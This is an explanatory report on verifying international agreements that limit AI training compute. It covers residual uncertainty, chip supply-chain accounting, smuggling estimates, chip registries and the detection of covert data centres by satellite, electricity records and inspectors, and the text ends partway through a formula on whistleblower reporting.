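# Verifying limits on AI compute and training when some uncertainty remains

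## What must a verifier establish, and why does some doubt always remain?

Verifying limits on AI compute means checking whether states and companies that have agreed to restrict AI training are keeping to their agreement. The subject borrows much of its vocabulary from nuclear arms control and exists for a similar reason. A state that holds back while its rival carries on may fall behind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that governments may therefore refuse any limits unless they can see that others are observing them.

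The verifier is the person or body that does the checking. It could be an international agency or the other state, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's arsenals. The inspected party is the state or company whose compliance is in question. Checking usually starts from a declaration, which is the inspected party's own account of its chips, models, data and workloads (the jobs the chips run).

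Some doubt about compliance remains even after the verifier has made every check that the agreement allows. Governments have to decide how much of this residual uncertainty they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) gives the example of the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev had offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable, not the results of a calculation. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the treaty that followed later that year did not cover underground tests.

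### Chips, training and thresholds

The AI models at issue here each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers train a model by running a huge dataset of text, images or other material through it and adjusting the weights slightly at each step to improve the outputs. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

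Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and the leading AI chips can do either, so an inspector who finds chips in a building can't tell from their presence alone whether they are training a new model or serving an old one. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley discuss a proposal they made with colleagues that manufacturers stop making training-capable chips for perhaps ten years and make "inference-only" chips instead.

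Compute is the processing capacity used to train or run AI. Analysts can measure it in chips, chip-hours or FLOP. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The total depends on how many chips ran, how fast they are, how much of that speed the developer used and for how long. So a thousand chips running for a hundred days can do the same amount of arithmetic as ten thousand of the same chips running for ten days. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip.

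A training threshold is the total FLOP above which an agreement forbids a training run or requires the developer to declare it. War on the Rocks considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China under which declared runs above the threshold may go ahead if the other side has advance notice and can monitor them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the same two countries would restrict the scale of training. The verifier's problem is similar in both cases, although a missed violation would be more serious under the second.

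Although the worry is about what models can do, the main reason to limit compute is that it is bulky. Training at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and sit in large buildings that need power and cooling. Baker and colleagues consider other things a verifier might track, but electricity has too many other uses, and datasets and algorithms take up so little physical space that accounting for them would be much more intrusive.

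Compute is a convenient measure, but it is only a proxy for capability. Even if a verifier establishes beyond reasonable doubt that a model took fewer FLOP than the threshold, the model might still be dangerous, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. Verification also leaves out small-scale activity. Baker and colleagues analyze only "large-scale" compute use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and they concede that a frontier model might not need to run at that scale to do harm.

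### Breaking the task into parts

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work according to whether the inspected party has declared the activity in question.

The verifier has to confirm that declared work took place as described and that the chips produced the model in the declaration. It then has to check that the work followed the rules, because a company might truthfully report that it trained a model on data that the agreement prohibits.

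A verifier must look for undeclared activity both inside and outside the known data centres. At the known sites, it must account for the use of all the chips to ensure that no large workload there goes undeclared. Elsewhere, somebody may hold chips in a covert data centre, one that the inspected party should have declared but did not, or may have spread them over many smaller sites.

If all declared uses comply and there are no undeclared uses, then all uses comply. This inference is valid, so any remaining doubt is about the premises. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier will never be completely certain of any of them and might, for example, settle for 90 per cent confidence.

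A regime built this way is about as strong as its weakest part. The usual measure of strength is the detection probability, the chance that the verifier finds a violation of a stated size within a stated time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false report about a workload but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a covert data centre. A party intent on cheating would choose the covert data centre, so the detection probability for the whole regime is about 30 per cent. Raising the 95 per cent to 99 would add almost nothing. The rule is only approximate, since a party might commit a smaller violation in each category and let them add up. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a margin, for instance by setting the cut-off for each part at half the cut-off for the whole regime.

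They then describe six "layers" of verification. A layer is a family of related methods which, fully developed, could cover the whole task without the others:

1. **On-chip security features:** functions built into the AI chips log traces of what the chips do, for confidential analysis.
2. **Network taps:** devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips, so that the verifier can compare it with the declared workload.
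3. **Analog sensors:** instruments such as power meters help to estimate how much work the chips did in total, while recomputation (running part of a declared workload again) tests whether the declared work gives the declared result.
4. **Whistleblower programmes:** employees get a protected channel, and an incentive, to report violations.
5. **Interviews:** inspectors question the people who work on AI and look for inconsistencies.
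6. **National intelligence:** states use their own agencies to gather human, cyber and signals intelligence.

The six layers are meant to provide redundancy, and Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent". That seems more convincing for the layers that rely on hardware than for those that rely on people. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could fail together, because both would reveal little if only a few employees, all of them loyal, knew of a violation. However, the layers that rely on people are the ones that states could set up soon. On-chip features might eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but engineers have yet to build or seriously attack many of the devices that the technical layers need. The analysis rests on published literature and 18 expert interviews, and RAND released it as a working paper before formal peer review.

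### Ten data centres and an eleventh

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it should contain. Verifying these two properties requires different kinds of evidence.

Suppose a state declares ten data centres, and inspectors visit all ten, count the chips and find every figure accurate. They have confirmed that the declaration is correct, but even repeated visits might not show whether it is complete, because the ten sites may contain no evidence of an eleventh. To test completeness, the verifier has to check whether other evidence, such as chip sales, satellite images, electricity use or the testimony of insiders, points to a facility missing from the list.

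A search for hidden data centres will usually find none, and how much that reduces doubt depends on how good the search was. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an eleventh data centre exists, and uses search methods that would find one 70 per cent of the time. In 100 such situations, 20 would involve a hidden facility, and the search would miss 6 of them. It would also find nothing in the 80 situations with no hidden facility. A search that finds nothing therefore leaves a probability of 6 in 86, or about 7 per cent, that the eleventh exists. (This assumes that the search never raises a false alarm, meaning a finding of violation against a party that has complied.) The probability falls to zero only if the search would be certain to find any hidden facility. The 70 per cent is itself partly a guess, because a verifier has no list of the facilities that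 past searches failed to find.

Inspectors face the same difficulty inside the ten buildings. They can confirm that the declared workloads ran, but they also need to know that nothing else did. This is easier here because the number of chips is known and each chip can run for at most 24 hours a day. Once the verifier has matched declared work to nearly all of the available capacity, little is left for undeclared work. Outside the buildings, there is no comparable limit unless somebody knows how many chips exist in total.

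### Measurement error, things unseen and access refused

Residual uncertainty has several origins, and it helps to keep them apart because they respond to different remedies.

Measurement error is the most familiar source of doubt, because verifiers sample and approximate. They might recompute a small part of a training run, or estimate FLOP from a data centre's electricity use, which Wasil and colleagues think may reveal only large violations. Below a certain size, a violation can't be distinguished from noise. Better instruments and more samples help, but the verifier must still decide how large a discrepancy to treat as suspicious, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms.

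More precise measurement does not help a verifier find undeclared sites such as the eleventh data centre, because even a perfect power meter gives no information about a building it isn't attached to. The verifier needs a wider search, or a second source of information that would conflict with the declaration if something were missing. In practice, a verifier may not know at first whether it has measured imprecisely or missed something. If sales records imply 100,000 chips in a country and inspectors find 97,000, the other 3,000 could be clerical mistakes or scrapped hardware, or they could be running at a site the inspectors haven't found.

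Doubt can also remain when the verifier knows where it wants to look but the inspected party refuses access. How much a refusal matters depends on the method. Five of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues review, including satellite imagery and customs data, need little or no consent from the suspected state. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need permission, and tracking or reporting by the chips themselves needs rules about hardware. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors may already treat it as a sign of a more serious one.

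That rule helps, but some doubt remains because an innocent party can have good reasons to refuse. War on the Rocks lists what a monitor might learn while checking a single training run: how fast the state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. A government doing nothing illegal might still want to hide all of that. If the agreement lets it do so, the verifier cannot tell its silence from a guilty government's. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should escalate gradually, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to focused investigation, more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of the data centres concerned or partial penalties.

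### Where matters stand at the end of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The letter asks the US government to back an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It seeks the means to pause but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, does not call for a pause.

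The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, which counted more than 1,100 names on the first day. By August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, put the number above 1,300 and recommended that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The letter shows that many of the people whose work a verifier would check think the tools are missing, but it is not evidence about which tools would work.

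No binding international limit on AI training appears to be in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it would meet by November. The passages from both governments' statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for an exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents, but do not mention limits. The two presidents later reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included it, and quoted Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".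 Nautilus reported in November that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The existing restraint comes from companies acting alone, such as Anthropic's decision to delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks only law would secure wider compliance.

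The technology is also at an early stage. Several chip designers have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed test without revealing their secrets to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable adversary could break the existing versions, and that the technical layers in general will remain open to circumvention until there is much more research. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they say they think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One version of that effort would mean installing special-purpose verification hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust for confidential checks.

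An agreement reached before any of this is ready would look rather different. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, suggests in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better tools would let the parties switch the data centres back on for permitted work.

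## How closely can the world's AI chips be counted?

If a verifier knew how many AI chips had entered a country, it could subtract the ones it had found and see how many were missing. This would give it a way to look for the eleventh data centre without knowing where to look, because the chips running there must have come from somewhere. The calculation is a stock account:

> unaccounted quantity = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − chips located

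A positive result doesn't show why chips are missing, as with the 3,000 in the earlier example. A negative result means inspectors found more chips than the country should have, so some probably arrived unrecorded. Smuggling a chip across a border changes two national accounts but not the world total, because imports and exports cancel out worldwide.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Records of AI chips are best at the manufacturing stage, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, describes the main bottlenecks. ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors and also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory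 that AI chips need. Together, these companies should know how many wafers went into production, how many working processors came out and how many finished units left the packaging lines.

A verifier could check these records against one another. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, describes a public dataset that estimates how much logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use. The same method would be much more precise with the suppliers' own figures. If suppliers had delivered 8 million memory stacks for a chip that takes eight, the packaging plant could have finished at most 1 million chips. A plant that reported only 800,000 would have to account for the other 1.6 million stacks, perhaps as breakages or spare stock. The verifier would need to do this separately for each chip model because chips differ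 in memory, size and yield (the share that come out working), according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

Chips become harder to track once the designer sells them. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its invoice may name a company that will never run the hardware. Nvidia has the record of the first sale, the server maker has the record of the next one, and customs authorities have the import and export declarations. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, vendors book revenue when they deliver to the immediate customer, and weeks or months can pass between delivery and a working data centre. So at any moment, some chips will be in a warehouse or on a lorry for innocent reasons.

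Even an accurate sales record can mislead. US prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an intermediary company, which allegedly redirected the servers to China. If the allegations are true, an invoice naming the intermediary would have identified the buyer correctly but would not have shown where the chips would end up.

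After chips are installed, the owner's asset register should list them, and inspectors can compare the register with what is in the racks. But the owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so a verifier would ask the cloud company for a list of chips and the developer how it used them.

Disposal is probably the weakest stage in the count. Owners may write off old chips, resell them or send them to recyclers, and no international register of scrapped AI chips appears to exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not explicitly allow for retired chips, because sales have grown so fast that retirements hardly affect the total. That is reasonable for estimating the world's compute, but a verifier has to be stricter, because owners could easily claim that missing chips were scrapped, and this would be hard to disprove afterwards. A verifier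 would want to watch the destruction, or at least examine the remains.

All this makes new chips much easier to track than chips already sold. For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the parties follow every chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility, by default refuse transfers outside the regime, and halt production at any factory they cannot track. They expect this would be enough today because inspectors would have only a handful of factories to watch. Chips already sold are spread among cloud companies, private firms, laboratories and resellers, and nobody has to report where they are.

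Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, though, not commercial, legal or sovereignty obstacles. The concentration of suppliers also helps less with counting chips in China than elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed. Counting China's chips therefore depends increasingly on the records of Chinese companies, which would be on the inspected side under an agreement with the United States.

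### Twenty million of what?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Epoch AI had catalogued the facilities that held 15 per cent of the total.

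These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly 25 per cent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) likewise equates 1 million H100-equivalents with around 5 per cent of the total.

The distinction matters because inspectors count physical chips. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, or uses the 16-bit rate if the chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. Newer chips count as more than one H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Older chips count for less. ChinaTalk's *How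 Much Compute Does China Have?* converts 197,789 of Nvidia's A100s into 62,363 H100-equivalents. At these rates, a shortfall of 1 million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 recent TPUs or more than 3 million A100s. A verifier would do better to count physical chips by model, and convert only when it needs to know how much computing power the missing chips have.

Epoch AI "traced" 15.7 million H100-equivalents to their owners by estimation, without following the hardware itself. Its *Methodology* starts from estimated sales and divides them up using Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates of each customer's share, and the customers' capital spending. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the compute at the end of 2025, so a verifier with access to their accounting records could cover most of the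 world's stock. But the ownership estimates don't show where the chips are, since a company can own chips in several countries.

The "other" category includes the chips of CoreWeave, dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and national laboratories, so it should not be read as a count of missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

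The bound is doubtful. A chip can have a known owner and an unknown location, so a government that wanted a secret facility could fill it with chips owned by a company on the list. The totals are also not accurate enough to support the bound. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "other". The mistake had inflated both that category and the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, which is about as large as the supposed maximum.

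The figure of 15 per cent for catalogued facilities is already out of date. By 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute across 86 sites, and Epoch AI has since extended the list to 99. Most of the remainder is presumably in ordinary data centres that the researchers have not got to yet. (How well a search can find facilities that somebody wants to hide is the subject of the next section.)

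Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Its ownership data put Chinese companies' share at only a little over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The two figures measure different things over different periods, and the lower one leaves out smuggled chips, so they may not conflict. A verifier who found such a difference between two sets of official records would still want an explanation.

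### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and estimates of the resulting smuggling indicate roughly how many chips can move without appearing in official figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's compute but roughly a third of China's.

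Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered that total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to account for unnoticed cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's grey market by the estimated volume per seller, which gave about 700,000.

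The agreement is encouraging, but the scaling for undetected cases involves much guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is detected, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of around 140,000. ChinaTalk's cumulative estimate, as Epoch AI reports it, was 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's model of the grey market uses parts of the CNAS method.

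Epoch AI's database includes one case in which a company's chip imports can be compared with an inventory of its sites. According to press reports, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, and Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 across the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000, more than a third of the imports, for an investigator to ask about. The reports raised the possibility that these chips had gone to China, but this is unproven, and Epoch AI's model allows for none having gone there.

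### How large a gap is suspicious?

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with the same problem. At a plant that handles uranium or plutonium in bulk, as powder or liquid, the operator takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with the stock at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when the operator is honest, because scales and samples are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore compare it with its standard error, roughly the gap that measurement error alone typically produces.

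The same method works for chips. If the errors in the separate entries are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares:

> σ(gap) = √(σ²(received) + σ²(exported) + σ²(scrapped) + σ²(located))

In an invented example, a verifier estimates that a country has received 1,000,000 chips, with a standard error of 30,000, and scrapped 20,000, with a standard error of 10,000. The country has exported none, and inspectors have located 960,000 with no significant error. That leaves 1,000,000 − 20,000 − 960,000 = 20,000 chips unaccounted for, with a standard error of √(30,000² + 10,000²), or about 31,600. A gap of this size is well within the range that honest mistakes would produce.

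It is not much comfort either. Suppose the verifier will accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it should then act only on gaps larger than 1.645 standard errors, or about 52,000 chips. A party that diverted exactly 52,000 would have an even chance of escaping, because the errors are as likely to shrink the measured gap as to enlarge it. For a detection probability of 90 per cent, the diversion must exceed the alarm level by another 1.28 standard errors:

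> smallest diversion reliably found ≈ (1.645 + 1.28) × 31,600 ≈ 93,000 chips

So a verifier that knows the number of chips received to within 3 per cent can reliably detect only a diversion of more than 9 per cent. Whether 93,000 chips are enough to matter depends on the limit in the agreement, which a later section covers.

By this formula, better records of the number of chips received would help most. Halving the error in that number would lower the smallest diversion the verifier could reliably detect to about 53,000 chips, whereas removing all doubt about scrapping would lower it only to about 88,000. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would lower it to about 67,000, but the verifier would then wrongly accuse an honest party in one account out of five.

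Public estimates are far too imprecise for verification. In most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly a fifth of the estimate. For a million chips, the standard error would be 200,000 and the smallest diversion a verifier could reliably detect would be almost 600,000, so the verifier would need the companies' own records.

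Even well-kept records might contain errors that the formula misses, because it assumes that errors in different entries are independent. When ten suppliers' figures each have a standard error of 3,000 chips, independent errors give the total a standard error of about 9,500, but a mistake shared by all ten raises it to 30,000. The formula also doesn't account for deliberate falsehood. An inspected party that falsely reports some chips as scrapped reduces its gap by that number.

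### Serial numbers and missing records

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution because they come in whole units. Nuclear accountants also distinguish countable items from bulk material. If a facility handles only sealed, countable items such as fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation.

If every chip has a unique serial number and the manufacturer has kept a list, the verifier can check individual chips instead of estimating totals. It looks for each number among the chips that inspectors have located, that customs officers have recorded leaving or that someone has watched being destroyed. Some mistakes will remain, such as misread labels and duplicate entries. But if this method reduced the errors for chips received and chips scrapped to 1,000 each, the smallest diversion reliably found would fall from 93,000 chips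 to about 4,100. The gap of 20,000 in the example would then be far too large to blame on error. The verifier would also know which 20,000 chips were missing and who had them last.

A chip registry turns such a list into a running record of each chip's owner and location. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification, and seven include a registry. Keeping a registry accurate as chips move is harder than setting it up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses two ways to do this.

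Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if inspectors had access to the buildings.

The alternative is to have the chips report their own location. Servers in known places send a chip a message, which it answers using a secret key stored inside it, and the servers time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because networks add delays. The method can therefore place a chip in a region but not in a particular building, which might make it more acceptable to the inspected party. It needs new chips, or an extra processor beside each existing one. It also depends on the key staying secret, because if someone extracted the key, the registry could show a chip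 where it no longer was. A chip that is broken or switched off will not answer, so someone would still have to check on it in person.

Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. However, tracking has to start from a complete list of chips, which may not exist for those already sold.

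Suppose that, in the country with 1,000,000 chips, 700,000 arrived with full serial records. The other 300,000 came earlier, through resellers, and the whole error of 30,000 comes from estimating how many of these there were. Inspectors can register every old chip they find, but the ones they don't find were never on a list. No unmatched registry entry would show that they are missing, so the error stays at 30,000. If another million chips arrive the next year, all of them registered and located, the smallest diversion that inspectors can reliably find is still 93,000 chips, although it falls from 9.3 to 4.6 per cent of the country's stock.

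Manufacturers' archives might fill some of the gaps. If a designer kept the serial numbers for each old shipment, a verifier could trace each chip's first sale, though probably not later ones. The oldest chips are likely to be the hardest to count. ChinaTalk is least confident in its figures for China's early purchases of A100s, because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide. It is more confident about later legal sales, when Nvidia was making separate models for China.

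The problem would eventually shrink as old chips wear out and become a small part of the total. Epoch AI notes that sales are growing so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's compute even if no chip ever failed. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, delaying a registry by nine months would roughly double the compute that enters the account without proper records.

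## Could a covert data centre stay hidden?

Chip records might show that 20,000 chips are missing, but somebody still has to find the building they are in. The systems that engineers are designing to check declared chips don't help find it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for one such system, leaves aside data centres that the verifier does not know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that monitoring must cover any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

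1. preventing escape from the control regime, which means making sure that monitored facilities keep to the rules;
2. preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, which means making sure that all new chips go to monitored facilities;
3. detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that are outside the regime.

Koopmanschap and Barten then ask how well each method would work as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Monitoring declared facilities should still work, because inspectors can watch every chip there and, if they remain in doubt, have the power cut to the whole building. Tracking new chips should also work as long as so few factories can make them. Finding hidden facilities gets harder, because a small facility looks more like an ordinary building and there are many more ordinary buildings of that size. They conclude that finding hidden facilities would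 be the first method to fail. Two of the eight proposals they compare include no way to do it.

If the parties could track every new chip, the verifier would have to search for hidden facilities only once, when the agreement began, because no more chips could reach them afterwards. In practice, it would probably keep looking, since the first search might have missed a facility.

Koopmanschap and Barten's main result is that facilities nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW of power. Detection gets much worse below that size.

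### Satellite images

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside, where a satellite can photograph it without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes:

| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Other places with a similar constant load |
|---|---|---|---|
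| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, large university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Units that look like ordinary air conditioning | Mid-size businesses, of which the US has millions |

The largest of the three data centres stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. Its 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of tall cooling towers beside a building that size would look odd. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. The two smaller data centres would not look unusual.

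These limits concern power, and newer chips do more work per watt. If chips became twice as efficient as the H100, a 10 MW site would hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s.

The 10 MW figure comes from Joshua Clymer's test of a classifier he published in 2025, a program for detecting data centres in images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

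That is weak evidence for a sharp threshold at 10 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's performance might start to fall anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that it can't recognise small facilities, since a program with a 50 per cent chance of recognising each one would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The perfect score on large facilities is strong evidence only if there were many of them, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number. If there were only ten, a program that recognised 90 per cent of large facilities would still get them all right about 35 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis and isn't a lower limit on what a verifier could find, because more effort might reveal smaller facilities and intelligence agencies may have abilities that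 open research doesn't reflect.

Finding data centres across a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. If a verifier ran an image-recognition program on pictures of a million buildings and it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, the verifier would have 10,000 false leads to follow up. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellite images as a first filter and confirming any matches with other evidence.

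Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres shows how much that other evidence can matter. Its researchers found candidates in public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details using permits, company documents and satellite images. In an example quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, they concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at one site, based partly on turbines that looked connected and partly on Elon Musk's earlier tweets. The owner of a covert facility would presumably avoid such public statements.

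Thermal images might help to show whether a known facility is running. In January 2026 the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reported SatVu's claim that the image shows which chillers and transformers are active. The claim comes from the company selling the images. The mine is also one of the largest in the country, so the image isn't evidence about sites of 10 MW. Heat alone also wouldn't show whether the chips were mining bitcoin or training a model.

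Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures, from the side as well as from above, but the pictures still show only the outside of the building. The inspected party can also refuse access to the airspace.

### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity at some hours than at others, whereas a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load. A verifier could look for such a load in utility records if the utilities cooperated, but the records would not cover a facility that generated its own power.

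A constant load of 10 MW is easy to see in the records, but many things other than AI data centres produce one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, which is as much as 75,000 H100-equivalents would draw. At 1 MW, the possible sources include supermarkets and telephone exchanges, and at 0.1 MW, constant loads are too common to help identify a data centre.

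The records are more useful when combined with images. Records may show that a building that looks like a warehouse draws far more power than a warehouse should, and images may show suspicious cooling equipment at a site with an ordinary electricity bill. The two methods work in different ways, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as independent, but both get weaker as the facility gets smaller, so a small site is likely to escape both.

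### Inspectors and insiders

An inspector can recognise a rack of AI chips in a data centre of any size, but deciding which buildings to enter is difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If 100 teams each inspected one site a week, they could visit all the larger ones in 3 to 13 weeks, but would need about two to six years to visit all those above 0.1 MW. The estimates cover only buildings known to be data centres, and probably miss many company-owned and Chinese ones.

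Inspectors looking for a covert facility usually need a lead. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which the verifier can demand to see a place it suspects. Such an inspection comes close to proving whether the suspicion is correct, provided the state lets the inspectors in.

The lead might come from an insider, such as one of the builders, technicians, suppliers or researchers that a data centre needs. A whistleblower programme needs a reporting channel that the government can't block. To conduct interviews, the verifier needs access to the staff and has to know whom to ask for. Two of the proposals would also monitor where AI researchers work, presumably so that the verifier would notice if a group of specialists disappeared.

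Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a size at which these methods fail, but they note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. The effect can be large. If *n* people know about a facility and each has an independent probability *r* of reporting it within a year, then

> probability of at least one report = 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

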